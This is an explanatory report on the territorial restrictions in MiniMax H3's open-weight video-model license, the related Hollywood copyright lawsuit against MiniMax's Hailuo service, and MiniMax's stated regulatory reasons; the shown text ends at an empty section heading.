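# MiniMax H3's geographic ban compared with earlier region-restricted open-weight licenses

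## What is MiniMax H3, and what does a license on downloadable weights do?

MiniMax H3 is a video-generation model from MiniMax, an AI company based in Shanghai. It produces clips of up to 15 seconds, with sound, from a written description and optional reference images, video and audio. MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July 2026 and three days later published its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, but the license grants no rights in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

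### The company and its model

Yan Junjie, Yun Yeyi and Zhou Yucong founded MiniMax in December 2021, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. The company develops language models and consumer products such as the character-chat app Talkie and the video service Hailuo AI. It is growing fast but had a net loss of $358 million in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026). Revenue in the same six months was about $117 million, 60.8% of it from outside mainland China, according to 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (2026).

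MiniMax earns most of its money abroad, and it can still sell access to H3 in the four large foreign markets it excludes, because the exclusion covers only the weights. Customers everywhere can pay to use H3 on MiniMax's servers, according to MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!*, a question-and-answer thread on the model's download page.

H3 takes in text, images, video and audio together. In its launch post, MiniMax gives the example of a prompt that borrows a camera movement from one video, has a character from a picture sing, and matches the vocals to an audio file. Developers had mostly built separate systems for jobs such as animating a still picture or editing existing footage. MiniMax trained H3 on all of these jobs at once, using ordinary language to describe how the reference material relates to the finished clip. MiniMax aims the model at commercial work, including advertising,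 online shopping and games.

According to the model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, MiniMax H3 generates videos of 4 to 15 seconds at 24 frames per second, with stereo sound and stable support for dialogue in 11 languages. One request can include up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, but no more than 12 files total.

H3 ranked near the top of its field at release. Artificial Analysis compares video models by showing people pairs of clips and turning their choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. On 3 August 2026 H3 led its list for editing video with sound, at 1,130 points, according to 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026). Google's Gemini Omni Flash was among the models behind it. H3 also placed second for making video from text and third for making video from an image, and no open model had topped one of these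 video rankings before, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*. Wan 3.0 took the lead in editing within the month, with 1,189 points in a snapshot in *MiniMax H3 Developer अब लाइव है*, a page from Atlas Cloud, which sells access to models.

On launch day, MiniMax said it planned to publish the weights "in the coming days, subject to applicable laws and regulations". It wanted to support the open-source community, get H3 working on more kinds of chips, and let users build customized versions. The launch post named no excluded countries. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026) reported on 3 August that the files had appeared that day on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They came with the MiniMax H3 Community License, which includes a territorial term, a clause that makes permission depend on where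 the user is located, is based, or uses the model.

### What is in the download

A neural network computes its output by applying a long series of arithmetic operations to its input. The weights are the numbers in those operations. Training adjusts them gradually until the output is good. After that they stay fixed, and the developer can save them to a file like any other data.

H3 makes a clip in three steps. An encoder converts the prompt and any reference material into numbers, a large network predicts the picture and sound together in compressed form, and decoders expand the result into frames and stereo audio. The large network has 33 billion parameters, or weights, which take up about 66 gigabytes at two bytes each. That matches the 66.3 gigabytes listed in *MiniMax H3*, a guide from the vLLM project, which develops a program for running models. MiniMax supplies one version of this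 network that works from text or a clip's first and last frames, and another that works from mixed reference material. Together with the encoder and decoders, the two versions take up roughly 195 gigabytes.

That is a lot to download over a home internet connection, but it fits on an ordinary external drive. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, had H3 running on a MacBook Pro by 4 August. He downloaded about 115 gigabytes of files, including another group's compressed copy of the main network, and asked for a video of a rainbow-colored skunk leaping over a log in a supermarket. The clip took just under 45 minutes to generate. Willison found the picture impressive but called the sound "weird speech-like garbage", which he attributed to giving no instructions about audio.

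### Downloaded weights and hosted access

Most people who use a commercial video model never receive its weights. They send a prompt to a hosted API, the provider's computers run the model, and the finished clip comes back. Because the provider handles every request, it can screen or refuse prompts, charge for each clip, close accounts, and block whole countries. MiniMax cites protections for minors, copyright measures and content controls as safeguards it can apply to H3 this way.

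When users download the weights, the computing happens on their side, and the developer sees neither the prompt nor the clip. *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源*, a launch-day article from 雷峰网, argues that advertisers, film companies and game studios do not want to upload their unreleased products, scripts and characters to someone else's service. Running the model privately also lowers the cost of each clip for heavy users and permits fine-tuning, which means training the model further on one's own material, for example to keep a game character's appearance constant. Fine-tuning produces a derivative model, which is a model made by changing another model's weights.

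The same independence explains why a developer cannot recall a model. MiniMax could delete its Hugging Face page, put new terms on the next version, or ask other websites to take down their copies, but none of these steps would change the files people have already downloaded. MiniMax also cannot stop someone from using the downloaded part of H3 by closing their account, because making a clip with it does not require one. Nor can it disable the model by withdrawing an app or sending out an update, because H3 runs in several programs that other groups maintain, including ComfyUI, a popular tool for building image and video workflows.

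Copies also spread quickly. On the day of the release, users could already get repackaged versions of H3, some compressed to run on smaller machines. A little over three weeks later, total downloads had passed 24 million, according to *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (江, 2026). One user or automated system may download the same file many times, so downloads don't equal users. Still, nobody could now list everyone who has H3. MiniMax acknowledges this in the license thread, where it writes that its main concern is "the ability to control compliance after open weights leave our infrastructure".

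MiniMax kept some control by holding back two parts of the system. One rewrites a user's prompt and reference material into the structured description that H3 works best with. The other raises the picture from 768p, roughly the sharpness of basic high-definition television, to 2K. Both run only on MiniMax's servers, so the company can refuse anyone access to them. Someone who uses only the download gets a lower resolution and has to prepare the prompts by hand.

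But this hold is weak and getting weaker. MiniMax publishes instructions for replacing the prompt system and plans to release the 2K part once it is ready. 江 reports that by early November a team connected with Nvidia had released its own tool for regenerating H3's clips at 2K and 4K.

### What a license is

A license is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe somebody's right. For software, that right is usually copyright, which reserves copying, changing and distributing a work to its owner. A license can let others do these things but limit the permission to certain people, uses or places. Film companies, for example, have long sold the right to show a film country by country, so a distributor with only the French rights may not release the film in Japan.

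The H3 license uses the same technique, granting permission only in certain places. It does not make H3 illegal in Germany or South Korea, which MiniMax has no power to do. People outside the permitted places are in the same position as anyone who has a copy of a work but no license for it, unless MiniMax grants them one separately.

The effect of lacking permission depends on whether the law gives MiniMax an exclusive right over the weights. If it doesn't, people can copy them without MiniMax's permission. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled, because an automatic process produces the numbers without a human author choosing each one.

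Developers therefore often write their licenses to work as contracts too. A contract does not depend on copyright, and it can require things that copyright law never would, such as reporting how a model is used. But it binds only those who have agreed to it. Someone who clicks "accept" before downloading has plainly agreed, but agreement is much harder to prove if someone gets the file from a friend or a mirror (a copy hosted by a third party) and never sees the terms.

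A copyright license or a contract determines what a court might order after someone violates it, and it influences people who want to avoid a lawsuit. Neither can stop a downloaded file from running.

### Open-source and community licenses

The usual test of whether a license is open source is the Open Source Definition, a list of criteria kept by the Open Source Initiative, a US nonprofit. The license must let anyone use, change and share the software, and it may not discriminate against any person, group or field of activity. A license that excludes competitors, the military or the inhabitants of a country does not meet the definition, so H3's geographic ban is enough to disqualify its license.

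In October 2025, MiniMax released an earlier model, M2, a language model for programming, under the open-source MIT license, as *Open-Weights Coding Leader* reported. The license lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice with it. It has no territorial restrictions, so a developer in London could build a product on M2 without asking permission.

H3 came with a "community license", a term with no fixed legal meaning that AI companies use for licenses they write themselves. These licenses typically let many people use a model for free but add limits that the Open Source Definition would not allow, based on what users do with the model or who they are. H3's license allows free commercial use only by companies with revenue under $20 million, according to The Decoder. The territorial term is a similar restriction, but it shuts out hobbyists and university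 laboratories as well as large companies.

People use terms like "open source" loosely for such releases. Chinese news reports said H3 had gone open source, and MiniMax calls it an "open-source release" in the model card. But DeepLearning.AI, an education company, used the headline *Minimax’s State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open*. One developer complained in MiniMax's thread that weights are "not meaningfully open" if many of the people they were advertised to cannot legally use them. "Open-weight" is more exact, because it means only that people can download the weights, whatever the license allows them to do next.

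Another user in that same thread doubted that the restriction would work at all, writing that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading H3 and that "only companies will comply not to risk it". That is a guess, but it points to the difficulty with any regional restriction on downloadable weights. MiniMax can withhold permission in four markets, but people there can still get the weights.

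## What does the H3 license forbid, and where?

The MiniMax H3 Community License lets people in most of the world download, run, change and share the model for free, on certain conditions. It also forbids them from showing H3-generated clips in the four markets where it grants no rights. This rule is easy to miss because a clip contains no part of the model.

Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. grants the license, according to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*, a clause-by-clause guide from 5 August 2026. MiniMax (2025) names the same company as the contracting party for its paid subscriptions. "Pte. Ltd." marks a private company in Singapore, but under the license, disputes go to Hong Kong courts and are governed by Hong Kong law. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to H3 and benefits if the license terms deter readers from downloading the model, so its guide is most useful where it quotes the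 license word for word.

### Where the permission ends

Section I.5 of the license defines the Excluded Territories as the United States, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union, according to the text Shinku copied into a discussion on the download page, *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. The rest of the world is the Applicable Territory. The EU has 27 members, so the ban covers 30 countries. Studios in Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members, have permission to use the model, but studios in Sweden do not.

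Section V.4 contains the ban. Outside the Applicable Territory, users may not "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the model or "any of their Outputs or results", as Atlas Cloud quotes it. Outputs are whatever the model generates, mainly video clips. The license repeats the ban as the first item in Exhibit A, its list of prohibited uses.

Most of those verbs concern the model. Running H3 on a rented server in Frankfurt breaks the rule even if the renter is in Bangkok. So does fine-tuning it on a machine in Virginia or sending the files to a colleague in Seoul. The ban on displaying Outputs is much broader. In an example from Atlas Cloud, a small advertising studio in Singapore downloads H3 and renders a five-second commercial on its own computer, which the license permits. The studio's client then runs the commercial in Berlin. Nobody in Germany has used the model, but the commercial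 is an Output displayed outside the Applicable Territory, which V.4 forbids.

If the studio makes the same commercial through MiniMax's hosted API, the client may run it in Berlin. The Community License applies only to the downloaded model, and the API's own terms set no territorial limit. The two clips could look the same, so Atlas Cloud advises customers to log the model, the date and the applicable terms for each clip they deliver.

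The wording Atlas Cloud quotes has no exception for the internet. A clip on a public website is visible in all four excluded markets unless whoever posts it blocks visitors from those markets. Read literally, V.4 would forbid a hobbyist in Jakarta from posting an H3 clip on an ordinary video site. In the license thread, one user asked MiniMax whether people in the excluded markets needed a formal license "just to post research outputs", and why the application form was on another company's website. MiniMax answered only the question about the website.

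It is also unclear how far the ban depends on where a user is based. V.4 goes by where an activity takes place, so an American who runs H3 on a laptop in Tokyo is inside the Applicable Territory. However, MiniMax says that "US-based persons" and "persons based in these regions" need separate permission. A New York studio that sends prompts to its own copy of H3 on a server in Singapore is a harder case, because "use" could mean what the staff do in New York or what the server does in Singapore.

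Shinku asked how Hugging Face, an American company that hosts the files, can distribute a model that nobody has permission to distribute in the United States. Another user replied with a link to MiniMax's explanation of the license, which does not discuss hosting. But MiniMax uploaded the files itself, so it has evidently accepted that Hugging Face will distribute them.

H3's encoder, Qwen3-VL-32B, has freer terms than the rest of the system. Alibaba released it under the open-source Apache 2.0 license, which has no territorial limits. People in Berlin can use the encoder, but it can't make a video without the rest of H3.

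### Conditions in the rest of the world

Inside the Applicable Territory, the main limit on business use is based on revenue. Under section IV.1, users whose commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year need "a separate, prior written authorization from MiniMax", which they request by email. Smaller businesses can use H3 without paying, but section IV.2 requires them to display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently in the user interface of any commercial product that uses it. Atlas Cloud says that, in its own interpretation, this applies to an app or website but not to every finished film. The license encourages but does not require users to label clips as AI-generated.

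Section III.1 also requires users to give a copy of the license to anyone who receives the model or uses a product based on it. Section V.2 requires users to bind those people to the restrictions in section V and Exhibit A, which include the territorial term. This extends the ban to people who have no dealings with MiniMax. If a company in Singapore builds a video app on H3, for example, its terms of service have to forbid customers from showing their clips in Berlin.

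This works less well for the advertising studio. Its Berlin client receives a finished commercial, not the model or an app, and may never learn that the license exists. Contract and copyright law determine whether the license could bind such a client, or even the studio.

Section V.5 also requires anyone who offers a service based on H3 to build safeguards against abuse, test and review them, provide a way to report problems, and suspend repeat offenders. Atlas Cloud expects these duties to cost more than the computing. Section V.3 forbids using H3 or its Outputs to improve any other AI model. Under section VI.1, a company that fine-tunes H3 owns the resulting model, but the territorial term still applies, so the company can sell it in Jakarta and not in Paris.

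The license also places the legal risk on users. MiniMax claims no rights over the clips, and section VI.4 makes users "entirely responsible" for them. Section VI.3 requires users to defend and indemnify MiniMax (cover its losses) if a third party brings a claim because of their use. If a film company sued MiniMax over a clip the Singapore studio made, the studio would have to pay for MiniMax's defense. Under section VII.2, MiniMax supplies the model as is, without promising that the model doesn't infringe anyone's rights.

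Such claims could realistically arise even when a user intends no infringement. Atlas Cloud points to one of MiniMax's own demonstration clips, an animated web page for a running shoe. The prompt included a photo of a shoe and named a well-known sportswear site as a style reference. H3 drew Nike's swoosh and the name of a Nike product line, both clearly legible, although the prompt did not ask for a logo.

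The terms on copyright are nearly the reverse for customers of the hosted API. MiniMax promises to defend them against claims that their use of the service infringes a patent or copyright, and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement up to a cap. In return, customers must report the claim promptly, let MiniMax control the defense and help with it, keep up their payments, and stay within the agreed uses. The promise excludes trademarks and people's likenesses, so it would not cover a claim over the swoosh. MiniMax may also use API customers' prompts and clips to improve its services.

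### Getting permission in the excluded markets

The hosted API is the simplest way to use H3 in the excluded markets. Customers there need no special permission and can choose the United States as their service region. Atlas Cloud charged $0.14 per second in August, or $0.70 for a five-second clip.

Those who want the weights can apply to MiniMax. According to its *Q&A About License*, which opens the license thread, the company "may authorize usage" after reviewing how the applicant plans to deploy the model and confirming that suitable safeguards are in place. 박 (2026) reported in *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* that MiniMax would consider the purpose, the distribution method, and how the applicant plans to comply with regulations. Applicants must commit to controls that comply with their local law.

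In the same thread, Ryan Lee, head of developer relations at MiniMax, linked to the form and wrote that those who apply "will auto get access". If that is accurate, no one at MiniMax examines an application before approving it, and the promised review either comes later or doesn't happen. One user had already asked how MiniMax would verify that licensees did not misuse the model, and the thread contains no answer.

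The application form, hosted on the Chinese office platform Feishu, required a company's full legal name. A developer asked what applicants without a company should enter so that the permission would go to the right person. According to Atlas Cloud, MiniMax answered "Personal/None". Hobbyists can therefore apply, but a permission made out to "None" would be awkward to rely on in a dispute.

Automatic approval would still be of some use to MiniMax, which would get a name, a contact and a promise to follow local law from each applicant. It gets none of these from an anonymous download. For applicants, the exclusion would amount to little more than registration.

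Some American companies have dealt with MiniMax directly. 江 reported in November that the projects involving authorization from MiniMax include the Nvidia-linked one that regenerates H3's clips at higher resolution. At about the same time, the American video company Pika released a derivative model, Pika H3 Flex, which needs fewer processing steps to make a clip and gives professional users more control.

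Since late August 2026, businesses have also been able to buy commercial licenses for H3 from Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, which announced that it was the only official reseller. Buyers get full commercial rights to their clips and may fine-tune the model and use it in client work. They may not run H3 as a service for others or resell the model.

Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) lists two plans. Professional is a monthly license for up to 10 users, and Enterprise is an annual contract with no user limit. Comfy publishes no prices for either.

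Enterprise customers also get versions of H3 that are not in the public download. The public weights are "distilled", meaning MiniMax trained them to reproduce a slower version's results in fewer steps. In the thread *Any plans to release a non-distilled base model for training?*, a user complained that fine-tuning distilled weights gives weak or broken results. Enterprise customers can fine-tune the undistilled version.

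Comfy describes its licenses as "available globally". If that is literally true, a studio in Berlin can buy the right to run H3 on its own machines and sell the results in Germany. But Comfy doesn't mention the Excluded Territories on its page, or say whether a German buyer must also promise MiniMax the compliance controls that the application form requires or whether the purchase replaces the application.

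Comfy sells only commercial licenses, so this arrangement doesn't help hobbyists and researchers in Berlin. Non-commercial users in the four excluded markets still need to apply to MiniMax, because V.4 of the August license also applies to them. ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that anyone can still run and fine-tune H3 at no cost for non-commercial purposes.

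### Did MiniMax change the terms for commercial use?

Comfy's announcement also conflicts with the August license within the Applicable Territory. Comfy wrote that people need a commercial license to run H3 locally for "business, client work, products, anything commercial". In August, Atlas Cloud described commercial use as free up to $20 million in yearly revenue, provided the product displayed H3's name. The Singapore studio would therefore have to buy a license according to Comfy, but not under the August text.

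MiniMax probably kept the free allowance when it signed the deal with Comfy. It had promised in its Q&A to communicate license changes clearly "instead of making silent updates", and neither Comfy's announcement nor its licensing page mentions an amendment.

On its page, Comfy tells everyone who runs MiniMax's models locally for commercial work, including the audio and music models, to get a license. But further down, it says that MiniMax's music model, Music 3, is free for companies with less than $20 million in yearly revenue. The blanket rule is therefore too broad for Music 3, and it may well be too broad for H3.

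There is some evidence against a free commercial allowance for H3. Comfy explains the free allowance for Music 3 but mentions none for H3, and ComfyUI Wiki reported that H3 stays free for non-commercial use only. However, Comfy sells licenses, so it has little reason to advertise an exemption. As a reseller, it also can't withdraw a permission that MiniMax has given. Only MiniMax could do that, by publishing new terms. A small company that relies on the free allowance would be wise to keep a dated copy of the license that came with its download.

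If the allowance still exists, a small company in the Applicable Territory has less reason to pay. It might still pay to get the undistilled weights, or to show its clips in the excluded markets if "available globally" covers that.

### The complaint about the launch, and "not yet"

MiniMax advertised H3 as an open-weight model at its launch on 31 July, but the restrictions became public only when it released the files three days later. The developer who called the weights "not meaningfully open" objected most to this delay, and asked why MiniMax had created so much excitement "without clearly communicating these restrictions before release". The developer also asked when MiniMax would lift the restrictions and what a hobbyist would have to show to get a license.

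In its Q&A, MiniMax argued that releasing the weights at once under a limited license, and extending the permission later, was better than holding them back until the law was clear in every jurisdiction, which might have taken a long time. The limit means "not yet", it wrote, "not ‘not ever.’" It promised to keep reviewing the list of territories and to listen to the developers affected, but it set no date and named no legal change that would end the exclusion.

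This is a reasonable answer to people who would have preferred no exclusion, since developers in Japan or Brazil got the weights months or years sooner than they might have otherwise. It does not answer the complaint about the launch, because MiniMax could have made the same choice and announced it on 31 July. The only hint in the launch post was a stock phrase about applicable laws, and few readers would have expected that to exclude four of the world's largest markets.

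MiniMax does not exclude these markets from all its releases. Music 3, released in August, has its own community license, which sets the same revenue threshold and requires users to credit MiniMax and prevent abuse. Comfy's summary of that license lists no excluded territories. Some users thought Music 3 was under Apache 2.0 because the license file mentions it, but Comfy explains that the mention refers only to Qwen3-8B, the language model MiniMax fine-tuned to make Music 3.

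The license for H3-Image, which MiniMax released on 10 November, also permits use only outside the United States, the EU, the UK and South Korea, as EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026) reported. The model creates and edits still images, and MiniMax describes it as an open-weight model built on H3. According to the MiniMax download page, H3-Image has a separate agreement from H3's, so the company could have shortened the list of excluded markets but kept all four.

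MiniMax excludes the four markets from its licenses for video and image models, but not from those for its music model or its programming model, M2. H3-Image may have the exclusion only because it derives from H3, or MiniMax may see the same legal risks in still images as in video. The second explanation would fit MiniMax's statement that visual likenesses and copyright are among its main concerns.

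The August terms for H3 still appear to be in force in December 2026. In the Applicable Territory, the model is free to use, including for businesses up to the $20 million threshold, unless Comfy's stricter account is correct. In the four excluded markets, people can use the model only through a hosted service or with separate permission. The Singapore studio still has no right under the Community License to show its commercial in Berlin.

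## Why did MiniMax exclude these four markets?

In the license thread, MiniMax writes that the exclusion of the United States "stems from our ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios". It attributes the exclusion of the EU, the UK and South Korea to changing regulation of AI-generated video.

### The stated reasons

MiniMax's reason for excluding the United States is a specific lawsuit that anyone can look up. Its regulatory reason for excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea is vaguer. MiniMax argues that video models face more complicated and faster-changing rules than text or code models, especially on copyright, content safety and likenesses of real people. It names only one law, the EU's AI Act, and writes that enforcement has begun while the practical requirements for video are still evolving. For the UK and South Korea, it cites "similar regulatory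 uncertainties" without naming a statute or a requirement it could not meet. Many other countries are also still working out how to regulate generated video, and MiniMax does not explain why it excluded these and not others.

The timing fits the EU part of the explanation. On 2 August 2026, the AI Act's transparency duties took effect and the EU's AI Office gained full power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose (broadly capable) AI models, according to 江. MiniMax published H3's weights the next day. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. MiniMax's 2025 revenue was $79 million, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), so a €15 million fine would have taken about a fifth of it. MiniMax has not said that the date influenced the license, and the timing may be a coincidence.

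Neither reason explains by itself why people in the four markets can still use H3 through the hosted API. MiniMax says it can supervise how H3 is used on its own servers but not on other people's computers. If a court ordered it to stop making clips of Darth Vader through the API, MiniMax could reject prompts that name him, check finished clips for his mask before delivering them, and tighten both checks whenever users found a way around them. It couldn't do any of this for a copy of H3 running on someone's laptop in Ohio.

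Users can also fine-tune a model to remove any restraint it has. A developer who had made an uncensored version of LTX 2.3, another video model, asked in the license thread about fine-tuning H3 on the same kind of material and offering the result on a website with filters for illegal content.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that MiniMax could filter hosted clips, not that it filters them well. MiniMax does not describe the copyright measures it applies to the API, and the Hollywood lawsuit is about a service that MiniMax itself hosted.

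### What the studios allege

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* against MiniMax in a California federal court on 16 September 2025. It concerns Hailuo AI, MiniMax's service for making images and videos. The other defendants are Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, MiniMax's Shanghai company, and Nanonoble, the Singapore company that now grants the H3 license.

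The studios allege that MiniMax copied their films and programs without permission to build Hailuo, and that Hailuo reproduces their characters. A subscriber who types a simple request for Darth Vader, Wonder Woman or the Minions gets a high-quality picture or video to download, and the Vader one carries Hailuo's branding. The studios call this direct infringement by MiniMax. They also allege secondary infringement, meaning that MiniMax is responsible for the infringing clips its subscribers make.

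Much of the studios' complaint is about how MiniMax advertised Hailuo, which it marketed as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The studios reproduce an Instagram advertisement with the Joker, a WeChat post with a Minion, and a promotion with Groot, Rocket Raccoon, Spider-Man and Supergirl. They also allege that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making clips of such characters, including "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park", according to *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

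The studios say MiniMax could easily have prevented this. Hailuo already had filters for violence and nudity, and other AI services had measures to protect copyrighted characters. The studios asked MiniMax in writing to stop before they sued, but they say it carried on.

The studios want damages and an injunction, a court order to stop the alleged infringement. US law allows up to $150,000 in damages for each willfully infringed work. The complaint lists about 500 registered films and programs, so the studios could win at most about $75 million on that basis. MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that MiniMax used its stock-market listing document to deny the allegations.

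### The refusal to dismiss

The case started slowly because the defendants were abroad. By December 2025 the studios had not shown that they had delivered the complaint to any of them, and Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. threatened to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tells Studios to Serve AI-Copyright Suit or Face Dismissal* (2025). The studios replied that the usual 90-day limit for delivering a complaint does not apply to foreign companies. They were trying to deliver it to MiniMax through the Hague Convention, a treaty on sending legal papers across borders, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

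In April 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. According to a summary by McKool Smith, a law firm that tracks AI lawsuits, the defendants argued that "MiniMax" is only a brand name, not a legal entity, and that Shanghai Xiyu had directed no business at the United States because any American contacts were Nanonoble's. Nanonoble added that the studios had registered copyrights in films but not in characters, and that any copying for training took place in China.

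Nanonoble also denied encouraging anyone to infringe, relying on a recent Supreme Court decision about the internet provider Cox Communications. Under that decision, a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it induced them to infringe or tailored its service to infringement.

Blumenfeld rejected the defendants' requests on Friday, 22 May 2026. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quoted the order by 8 a.m. California time that day, and Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026), published the next day, also dates the ruling to Friday. The date 26 May, which appears in sources such as the coverage list in Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* (2025), is when other outlets published their reports, after the Memorial Day weekend.

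The judge first had to decide whether an American court had jurisdiction (authority) over a company in Shanghai. He found sufficient contact with the United States as a whole in an application to register the trademark MINIMAX for use there, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*. The studios had listed many other contacts, including sales through the Apple and Google app stores, payments in dollars through Stripe, and copies of clips on Cloudflare's American servers. But Nanonoble appeared as the app's developer and received the subscription payments, whereas Shanghai Xiyu had filed the trademark application itself, which probably made the application harder to dispute.

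Blumenfeld also accepted that copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the film it appears in. The studios' lawyers had used Hailuo to generate what the court called "near perfect likenesses", and he found it plausible that the service readily infringes when prompted. His order includes one of their examples, showing the Star Wars robots R2-D2 and C-3PO, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss*. He also let the claim about training proceed. On secondary infringement, he found the advertising was enough to support the allegation that MiniMax had induced its users to infringe.

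The ruling does not establish that MiniMax infringed anything, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. The finding on jurisdiction is also provisional, because Blumenfeld had to resolve what he called "competing evidence" in the studios' favor for now.

### The counterclaim, and the case since June

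Nanonoble then argued that the studios had agreed to cover its losses. MLex's *Nanonoble says it's shieled from movie studios' US copyright claims* (2026) reported on 5 June that the studios' lawyers and investigators had signed in to Hailuo and accepted its terms of use to generate their examples. Those terms forbid infringing prompts and require users to indemnify Nanonoble against claims arising from their use of the service. Nanonoble argues that the investigators acted for the studios and bound them to the terms. If a court agreed, the studios could win the lawsuit and still have to pay the damages themselves.

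The studios answered in late June that the terms are not enforceable against them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI's Terms of Use in Disney's Answer* (2026) takes the counterclaim seriously, partly because the studios raised so many defenses to it. The studios want to use the examples they made as evidence of infringement without being bound by the terms under which they made them. Yet their own complaint cites the same terms, which send disputes to courts in the United States or Singapore, as proof that MiniMax consented to be sued in America.

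The counterclaim had not led to a ruling by about August, when Williams reported in *AI Litigation Tracker* that there were no notable developments more than a month after the studios' answer. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a judgment or settlement. MiniMax was therefore right to describe the litigation as ongoing, and no court has yet decided whether Hailuo's training or its clips infringed the studios' rights.

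### Does the lawsuit explain the American exclusion?

MiniMax launched H3 ten weeks after the ruling, clearly with the lawsuit in mind. Its response was curious because the studios are suing over a hosted service, yet MiniMax kept hosted access open in the United States.

The choice makes sense if MiniMax was mainly worried about clips it could not prevent. If the studios won an injunction, MiniMax could try to obey it on its own servers, but not on the machines of Americans who had downloaded H3 with its permission. Releasing the weights in America during the case would also have given the studios another complaint, that MiniMax was distributing an unfiltered tool for drawing their characters. H3 can reproduce other companies' intellectual property without being asked, as it did when it put Nike's logo in a demonstration clip.

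The same reasoning does not apply to the training claim, because any copying for training happened before anyone used the model, whether through an API or a download. If that claim were MiniMax's main concern, restricting the weights while leaving the API open would be a strange response.

MiniMax's exclusions match the lawsuit it faces, which supports the explanation. The studios' complaint covers images and videos, and MiniMax excludes the United States from its licenses for H3 and H3-Image. It apparently does not exclude the country from the license for Music 3, even though record companies are suing the AI music services Suno and Udio there, as Williams reports. A general fear of American copyright law would have been a reason to restrict Music 3 there too.

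MiniMax's accounts suggest that it does not expect the case to be ruinous. The company told shareholders that on 30 June 2026, five weeks after the judge let the case proceed, it had no material contingent liabilities, meaning possible costs that depend on uncertain events such as the outcome of a lawsuit. It had $1.32 billion in cash, so even the $75 million maximum would take less than 6% of its balance. The case alone therefore seems a weak reason to close a whole country to H3, but the accounts cover only what MiniMax might owe for Hailuo, and a new American release could have led to new claims.

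MiniMax could have excluded these markets because it believed that doing so might reduce its liability there, whether or not it legally would. The exclusion does not affect the trademark application on which the court based its jurisdiction.

### M3 and the EU

MiniMax's language model M3 offers a way to test the regulatory explanation. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a European Commission form. MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) names Nanonoble as the provider and Prighter as its EU representative. It lists 1 June 2026 as the date M3 was placed on the EU market, the Act's term for first making a model available there commercially, whether paid or free.

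M3 answers in text but can interpret pictures and video. According to the summary, MiniMax trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text), more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video, the highest brackets on the form. MiniMax also ticked a box to say it has signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, whose commitments include respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining.

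The form is due before a model goes on the market, but version 1.0 of MiniMax's form for M3 is dated 22 July, seven weeks after the model's release in the EU. MiniMax appears to have finished it late, 11 days before the AI Office gained its full powers. It launched H3 nine days after the date on the form. MiniMax was therefore not avoiding the EU in general, and it had just gone through one of the Act's main procedures for M3.

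MiniMax was not avoiding open weights in the EU either. 江 reports that the company released M3's weights on 12 June under a community license, and mentions limits based on revenue but none based on territory. MiniMax has no more control over a downloaded copy of M3 than over one of H3, so its argument about losing control of weights can't justify the exclusion by itself. It also needs its other argument, that generated video carries special risks. M3 can be trained on films and describe them, but it cannot generate video of Darth Vader or a real politician.

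This is consistent with what MiniMax says, but other motives would fit too. MiniMax might have preferred not to publish a training summary for H3, which would have to describe where the model's training video came from while the studios are suing MiniMax over the training of an earlier video service. However, the M3 summary describes that model's training video only as publicly available or licensed material from many fields. In the section for the most relevant websites that MiniMax's crawler visited, it lists categories such as patent repositories and document-sharing services, without naming any sites. The studios would have learned very little from a summary this general for H3. No document shows that the summary played any part in the decision, and since MiniMax offers H3 in the EU through the API, the exclusion may not have removed its duty to publish a summary.

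MiniMax appears to approve license applications automatically, which is harder to reconcile with the regulatory explanation. A company seriously worried about regulators in Brussels or Seoul would probably check what applicants planned to do with the model.

There is even less evidence about why MiniMax excluded the UK and South Korea. A company representative quoted by 박 in a Korean report listed much the same concerns as the license thread and did not cite a particular Korean rule.

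### Charging for open models abroad

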